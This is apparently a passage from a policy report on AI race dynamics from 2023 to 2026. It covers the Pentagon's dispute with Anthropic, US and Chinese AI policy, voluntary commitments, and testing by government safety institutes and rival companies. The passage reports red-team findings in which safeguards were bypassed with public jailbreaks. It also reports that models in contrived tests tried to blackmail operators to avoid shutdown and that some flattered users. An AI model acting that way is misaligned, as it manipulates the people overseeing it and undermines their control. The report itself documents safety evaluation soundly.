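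Most of the cost Anthropic described came from its customer, the Pentagon, whereas the 2023 texts had predicted that it would come from faster competitors. A race to the top depends on customers rewarding companies for being careful, but the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for it.

Anthropic's rivals took the work. On 27 February, the day after Amodei's refusal, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified use. The Pentagon tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. Anthropic's refusal therefore harmed the company greatly but did not leave the Pentagon without a frontier model for long.

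It is harder to say whether OpenAI won the work by accepting weaker limits. OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract had better safeguards than Anthropic's original one. It listed the same two prohibitions and a third, on automating other high-stakes decisions. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that critics doubted whether such limits would hold under existing laws and policies.

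OpenAI answered that later changes to the rules could not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. It also keeps its models on its own cloud servers, where it can run its safety filters. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle use a model on a distant server.

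OpenAI improved its surveillance terms within days. The first version restricted "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data, the gap Amodei had described. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Anthropic may have lost the contract and still influenced the terms its rival obtained. The public doesn't know which limits, if any, Google and xAI negotiated for their classified work.

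A company that sells to the military may state limits without ever being asked to cross them. In the dispute, Anthropic was asked to cross its limits and kept them despite severe consequences, so it probably meant them in 2024 and 2025 as well. There is no comparable test of the other three companies from those years.

### Telling a race from ordinary procurement

Armed forces buy useful technology whether or not there is a race, and suppliers who want the sale usually accept the buyer's terms. To establish a race between companies, investigators would need to find a company that gave up a limit it wanted to keep because a rival had accepted the work without that limit. Drafts of OpenAI's classified contract would help show whether its negotiators first asked for an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons. If they did, and settled for the conditional one because they expected a competitor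 to sign, the pressure came from the race. If they proposed the conditional wording from the start, it was an ordinary sale. For Google, investigators would need the documents in which managers discussed dropping the weapons pledge, to see whether they mentioned business that OpenAI or Anthropic had already won.

A race between armed forces would show more in how they test and control weapons than in how much AI they buy. A Pentagon directive cited in OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons in realistic conditions before anyone deploys them. Officers in a race would waive tests or give people less time to approve an attack, citing what an enemy had built or might soon build, whereas in ordinary procurement they would wait for a system to pass. A dated list of such waivers, with the reason for each, would be much better evidence than the value of the contracts. It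 would also help to know whether the same officers would restore the tests if they could verify that the enemy had restored its own. Officers who would still refuse want the weapon regardless of what the enemy does.

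## National talk of AI dominance and the policies behind it

Presidents of both parties said the United States had to lead in AI, but their policies differed. Joe Biden's administration gave AI companies new reporting duties, which Donald Trump's administration removed while speaking of dominance. This change fits the 2023 warnings, though the evidence that fear of China drove it is weaker than the speeches suggest.

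### Leadership before 2025

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In it, he wrote that the speed of AI progress compelled the country "to lead in this moment". Vice President Kamala Harris said America was already "a global leader" in AI, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023).

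Under the order, any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, several times as many as GPT-4 needed, had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower. The government could learn from these reports that a model was dangerous, but the order gave it no power to stop its release. Biden also promised to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

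His language was more competitive a year later. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". He told officials to speed up permits for data centres, visas for AI experts and military purchases of AI. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took the memorandum as a sign that the administration took the danger of losing "the global AI race" seriously. Talk of a race was therefore common in Washington before Trump returned to office.

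In the same memorandum, Biden ordered more testing, giving the US safety institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful behaviour without human direction. The Energy Department was to finish its first tests of a model for nuclear risks within 30 days of receiving it. Biden argued that such testing would help preserve American leadership, so fear of falling behind can also lead a government to test more. The institute's deadline fell in April 2025, three months after he left office. OpenAI named the institute among the outside testers of o3 that month, so some of this work continued after the change of president.

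### Dominance in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo anything that hindered that goal and write an action plan within 180 days. Companies no longer had to report their training runs and test results, and Trump did not replace that duty with another safety requirement.

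Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order is the clearest case from these years of a national government relaxing a safety rule while talking about a race. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks justified the repeal by saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, so the model can't have prompted the decision. The Republican Party had already promised the repeal on domestic grounds in its July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

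China's rules also weaken Sacks's argument. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment is largely a tool of political censorship, but companies must still satisfy the government before launch, a requirement Biden never imposed.

Vice President JD Vance took the administration's message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February, the third in a series that Britain started in 2023 to discuss safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies. The Washington Times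 (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also complained that regulation protects large incumbents, burdens small firms and can turn into censorship. Those objections would apply even if the United States had no foreign rival.

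More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Since the signatories pledged to promote access to AI, among other things, not signing was more a diplomatic snub than a rejection of a safety limit. The French hosts hoped the meeting would attract investment to Europe's AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). This gave them their own reason to talk less about danger.

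### The action plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The plan opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and compares this with the space race. In the White House (2025) announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable".

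The table compares the plan with the three earlier documents. It omits Vance's speech because the speech changed no rules. The July 2025 entries are recommendations that agencies still had to carry out and that Congress, in some cases, had to fund.

| Document | Safety requirements | Export controls | Computing capacity | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 order | Developers must report large training runs and test results | No new chip controls, but cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who train large models | Owners must report very large computing clusters | No change |
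| October 2024 memorandum | Voluntary government tests before release, plus classified tests for nuclear and hacking risks | No new chip controls, but more protection of AI secrets from foreign spies | Faster permits for data centres and power lines | No change |
| January 2025 order | Agencies must undo earlier actions that conflict with the goal of dominance | No change | No change | No change |
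| July 2025 plan | No new safety duties for AI developers, but more government testing and research | New controls on parts for chipmaking machines, possible location checks on chips, and a programme to export American AI to allies | Exemptions from environmental review, and federal land for data centres | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules |

The plan contains more about safety than its opening suggests. It describes the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood" and recommends a research programme on interpreting and controlling them. It also recommends that the renamed safety institute work with developers to test frontier models for weapons and hacking risks. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rule rather than rely on voluntary promises.

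They justified much of this work by citing the rivalry. They reasoned that because American models are ahead, the dangers in those models show what adversaries will soon have. They also noted that armed forces can't easily use AI whose behaviour they can't predict. These arguments support testing that helps the United States compete, but they give the government no reason to delay a dangerous American model that is ahead of its rivals.

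Other decisions made the promises on testing harder to keep. The plan called for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. But early in 2025 the administration had targeted all recently hired federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

One recommendation is that the Pentagon regularly compare how far American and rival security forces have adopted AI, and adjust its own adoption in response. If China did the same, the two countries could fall into the security dilemma that Arbel and Tokson described. The recommendation also closely matches the military race that Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2023. However, it concerns how much AI the armed forces use, and need not lead them to test the systems less.

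### State laws survived

Federal attempts to limit state AI regulation had little success by the end of 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. America's AI Action Plan, released later that month, proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". California passed SB 53 in September. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, but New York still enacted its own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act.

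California Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two AI safety bills a year apart. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers test powerful models before releasing them. Opponents had warned that it would help China, but Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. In 2025, when talk of a race with China was louder, he signed SB 53. That bill was milder and mostly concerned disclosure, so the race talk may have affected what legislators dared to propose, but it did not stop them from regulating.

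### Selling chips to a rival

American chip policy is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this to a shift in Washington during 2021 and 2022, from general worry about AI misuse to a specific worry that China would reach AGI first. A country can compete by slowing its rival instead of speeding itself up, and export controls do this without requiring any American company to take less care.

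The Trump administration kept many of the controls but loosened others. In May 2025 it was reconsidering rules that would have capped chip sales to countries such as India, Singapore and Malaysia, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025). By October, Phenomenal World (2025) described exporting American chips and models around the world as the administration's new priority. In December the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as evidence that Washington was not consistently racing.

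Sacks answered that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to be driven to make its own. That risk was real, since UTS (2025), a commentary from an Australian university, rated a new Huawei chip as comparable to the best American ones. Sacks also defined victory differently from people who feared Chinese AGI. He thought the United States would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack".

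Still, a general dislike of regulation explains the two policies better than fear of China does. Both freed American companies from a restriction. If beating China was the overriding aim, it was odd to spare American developers some paperwork while allowing sales of H200 chips that could give their Chinese competitors a great deal of computing power.

### Was China racing toward AGI?

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's action plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The plan called for countries to work together on assessing and testing for risks, but it set no binding limits on Chinese developers. It also suited China's interests, because China was cut off from the best chips and would gain from a norm of sharing technology. Trump's officials had listed countering Chinese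 influence in international bodies among their goals.

China's domestic policy is the best evidence that it mainly wanted AI to be widely used. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan focuses on spreading AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The country's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, where inventing the technology first does not decide who wins. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

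Chinese companies had more ambitious goals than these policies did. The heads of Zhipu and Alibaba said they wanted to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company had the same goal and that its main obstacle was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Liang's remark makes the spending evidence harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The gap could mean that China was not trying to reach AGI, or equally that Chinese companies could not buy the chips they would have spent more on. Relaxing the export controls is a partial test of the second explanation. If Chinese developers respond by building much larger models, the controls had been holding them back.

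Official language may also have been changing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which concludes that China was not obviously racing, cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase is cautious, and the Chinese term for "general artificial intelligence" can also mean general-purpose AI.

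The evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the government wanted AI to be widely used, while a few companies pursued AGI. A secret state project could have existed, but there is no public evidence of one. American officials were divided as well. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Trump's plan contained no such programme, and his adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If both governments mostly wanted their companies' products to spread, they were in a trade rivalry, where coming second is much less harmful than in a race to AGI.

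### Europe's retreat

The European Union also moved to ease its rules. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive.

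These changes mostly did not affect the rules for frontier models, though they resemble a race to loosen regulation. Companies asked for a delay to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but the duties took effect in August 2025. The EU therefore added rules for the most capable models in the same year that the US government removed its own.

### How companies used the China argument

Technology companies were using competition with China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. Transformer reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, bought a full-page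 newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

OpenAI used the argument most thoroughly. In its submission to the White House on the action plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freer use of copyrighted material for training. OpenAI would have profited from all three even if China had no AI industry. That doesn't make the argument false, but it makes the company's claims weak evidence of how serious the threat was.

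Companies also disagreed about how the United States should compete with China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports because he feared that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suited the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with developers who need them. The government could not satisfy both companies, so the goal of beating China can't by itself explain the policy it chose.

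Officials and companies influenced each other over several years. American alarm began in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the government imposed broad controls in 2022. People from the industry played a large part in shaping that policy. But Trump declared dominance a national goal before OpenAI wrote its submission, so the company was repeating the government's language on that point.

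The action plan is only weak evidence that OpenAI's lobbying worked. It recommended faster data-centre construction and more government use of AI, as OpenAI had asked, but did not mention copyright. Biden had already ordered faster permits in 2024, so officials may not have needed persuading.

By 2025 it was also hard to distinguish the lobbyists from the officials. Michael Kratsios, who signed the plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sacks had invested in several AI companies. The Trump administration released the plan at an event co-hosted by *All-In*, a podcast Sacks helps host, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

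### What would show that the talk changed safety decisions

The advice Trump's team wrote before 20 January 2025 would be the most useful evidence of whether rivalry with China led him to revoke the reporting duty. If the drafts recommended keeping this safety rule until someone raised China, the rivalry was the reason for its repeal. If they listed it for repeal along with Biden's other regulations, Trump would have revoked it anyway. Sacks's objection that China might not impose similar rules suggests another test. Officials who sincerely held this objection would restore the duty if China adopted an equivalent one that outsiders could verify.

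Investigators would look inside the companies for a test or safeguard that staff had planned but managers dropped, with a dated message citing the government's wish to win. They could also compare what developers told the government about their models before and after the revocation. If a company stopped sharing test results once it was free to do so, that would show the policy had an effect. Investigators would still need the drafts from January 2025 to trace that effect to the talk of a race.

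## Voluntary commitments, safety institutes and cooperation between rivals

While governments talked about winning, AI companies made safety promises to them and sometimes worked with each other. Competitors who can agree to be careful together are not trapped in a race, so this cooperation could be evidence against the 2023 warnings. There was more of it than the warnings suggested. But most of it required little sacrifice from the companies, and there is no public record of a joint arrangement delaying a frontier model between 2023 and 2025.

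### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Among other things, the companies promised to red-team new models, protect unreleased ones from theft, share information about dangers and publish the results of safety tests. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

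The first seven companies' promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release an untested model without breaking these promises. For the companies that joined in September, the administration changed the comparison to each company's own best model. All the companies intended to keep their promises only until regulations covered the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

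Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept these promises. In July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, a White House spokeswoman said Biden expected companies to meet their commitments. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) noted that it was now up to the companies to ensure they did. OpenAI had not clearly broken its commitment, because it had promised to test its models without saying for how long.

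Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether anything the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 satisfied each one. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

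| Commitment | Average score | What the companies could show |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many companies scored full marks because they made no such models, but the eight that did still averaged 84% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, and five published safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority |
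| Share information about dangers | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Help solve society's problems | 35% | None showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight scored zero |
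| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | None of the AI developers scored above 67% |

The figure for protecting weights is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the summary and 100 percent in the detailed table.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may still have done so. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company might also protect its model weights well but not describe how, since the details could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies, such as Salesforce, mainly build products on AI and may have few weights worth stealing.

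The low scores on public reporting are harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to publish this information. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but 11 published no safety evaluations. Those 11 did not necessarily all break the promise, because some may never have released a model powerful enough for it to apply.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. OpenAI, for example, had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 a year earlier. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices fitted the commitments better, in which case those companies promised to do what they were already doing.

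The scores also don't reflect whether testing was rushed. OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o but received full marks for red-teaming at the end of that year, because the indicators cover who tested a model and for which dangers, not how long the testers had.

### The Seoul commitments

The promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu. The British and South Korean governments had obtained the promises. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records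 that more companies had joined by 7 February 2025.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The other eight appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has published what.

| Result | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
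| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

More companies missed the February deadline than the table shows. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter AI safety, found that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly met every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus. The group counted Meta among the ten even though Meta had published a framework, so publishing one was not enough to pass its test.

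xAI posted only a draft on the day of the deadline and said it would finish the framework within three months. It missed that date too, 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version is dated 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline and six weeks after xAI released Grok 4.

Most of the companies that never published a framework were well behind the leaders. Inflection, for example, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. These companies' failure to publish did little direct harm if their models were less dangerous, but it weakened the agreement, which was meant to assure each company that the others were being careful too. Leading developers had less reason to trust a promise that more than a third of the signatories had not properly kept.

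Companies may also publish a framework without following it. Anthropic and xAI each reported in a survey that they had implemented most of their framework's measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The institute rated OpenAI's framework as still being implemented and could not tell how much of theirs Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented. The survey answers are weak evidence because the companies were describing themselves, and because xAI's framework promised less than Anthropic's and so was easier to implement.

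Chinese companies made similar promises at home in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording close to that of the Seoul commitments, with pledges to red-team models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do. DeepSeek signed, although it never joined the Seoul agreement. American and Chinese rivals therefore publicly accepted much the same standard, but neither side could check whether the other was meeting it.

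Writing a framework takes some staff time and need not delay a launch. The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous could burden a company far more, but by the end of 2025 no signatory had announced that it had stopped work on a model for this reason.

### What the safety institutes tested

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and launched its AI Safety Institute there. The United States announced its own that week. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more national institutes founded in the following two years, including the American one, but rates only Britain's as well resourced.

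The institutes could reduce the pressure to race in a way that no company could. A company has little reason to believe what a rival says about its own tests, but might believe a government laboratory with no product to sell. Government testers can also use classified weapons information that companies are not allowed to see. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), proposed that the institute could also pass information between companies when competition law or trade secrets prevented them from sharing it directly.

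The British institute had no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. According to its founding paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The American institute also depended on companies' consent.

Getting access to models before release was a problem from the start. At Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release. The following spring, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that it was an American company and should answer to American rules,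 while people at other companies worried about leaked secrets and slower releases.

The newsletter blamed the race among the laboratories and concluded that they could not be trusted to keep promises that conflicted with their business interests. Hendrycks runs the centre, so his own organisation was judging his prediction. The worry about slower releases does support him, but nobody published the text of the Bletchley agreement, so it is unclear whether the companies had promised to share every model. The British institute, UK AISI, gave a more positive account in May 2024, writing that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies.

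Access improved after that. Anthropic gave the British institute the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their models before and after launch. The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. They published their results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. (NIST is the federal standards agency that housed the American institute.)

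In the table, the figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model, taken from those already available.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Published results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Hacking, US tests | 32.5% solved (35%) | 45% solved (35%) |
| Hacking, UK tests at "apprentice" level | 36% solved (29%) | 36% solved (46%) |
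| Improving other AI models, US tests | 57% of the best human improvement (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, UK tests | 66% solved (64%) | 50% solved (67%) |
| Biology, US tests | Similar to other models and mostly well below experts, but sometimes above them when given specialist software | Similar to other models, and better with specialist software |
| Safeguards | Both institutes got round them | No published test |

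Neither model looked much more dangerous than those already on sale, although o1 solved three code-breaking problems that no other model had. The institutes shared their findings with the companies before release, when the companies could still act on them. They warned that the results were preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools, and a better one might have scored higher.

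The result on safeguards shows how little power the institutes had. The American testers defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases with tricks anyone could find online, and the British testers did so routinely, but Anthropic still released the model. The release was not necessarily reckless, since the model added little to what people could already do and other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses. But if the model had been dangerous, the institutes could only have advised Anthropic to wait.

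The safety institutes also needed practice working together. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on standard questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. They knew that some of these tests had become too easy to be informative, and NIST said the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly. The exercise was useful preparation, but it did not delay Meta, which had released the model months earlier.

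### New names and changed mandates

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. On 14 February, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It gained a team to study criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

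Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. That was only partly true, because the 2023 founding paper had listed harm to society, including biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy, among its four testing priorities. The institute gave up some of that work, at least on paper. It kept its work on the dangers at the centre of the 2023 warnings, and Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

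The American change went further. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for hacking and weapons risks under voluntary agreements, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In September it published a study that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The finding is useful for safety, and it also supported the government's goal of getting other countries to buy American AI.

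The renamed institutes continued to test American models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both bodies examined the company's defences against jailbreaks before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the latter two months after the American institute was renamed. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers made products safer without slowing the companies down. It also means that the companies had not yet had to choose between safety and speed in this testing.

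Developers still chose whether to give safety institutes access to their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the British institute one of its most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier models, so the refusal makes the cooperation of 2024 and 2025 look less settled.

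### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. This was probably connected to their promise to the White House that same month to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum published technical reports on how to write and carry out safety frameworks. It also worked with several charities to set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

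The Forum's six members were the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. They earned some points for belonging to the Forum, and membership may also have helped because rivals can improve their testing by exchanging methods. But the members were also the largest developers, with the most staff and public attention, so they would probably have scored well without the Forum.

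The Forum dealt with methods rather than release dates. Cooperating on methods was relatively easy, because a company that learns how a rival tests for biological risks becomes safer without falling behind. An agreement to release models more slowly would have been much harder to reach and might have broken competition law. xAI and the Chinese developers also stayed outside the Forum, so even a perfect agreement among its members would have left each worrying about rivals who had not signed.

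### Rivals test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

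Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and plans for terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with their delusions. In contrived scenarios, every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its operator to avoid being shut down.

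OpenAI's tests showed a trade-off between declining to answer and making things up. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but also made more things up. Claude followed its developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better.

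These findings are more convincing than a company's own system card because each tester had a commercial reason to look for faults in the other's products. That makes Anthropic's praise for o3 especially credible. The exercise also let each company try tests the other had designed, which could reveal weaknesses its own staff had overlooked.

The joint safety tests did not slow OpenAI or Anthropic down. All the models tested were already on sale, and both companies released new ones in August before they published the results. The tests also didn't make the companies less competitive. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use. It said it would still allow access for safety tests. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the two matters were unrelated and that he expected competition to remain fierce.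 Companies can evidently cooperate on safety while competing for customers, but only a joint test of an unreleased model, with its launch depending on the result, would show whether they would put safety first.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

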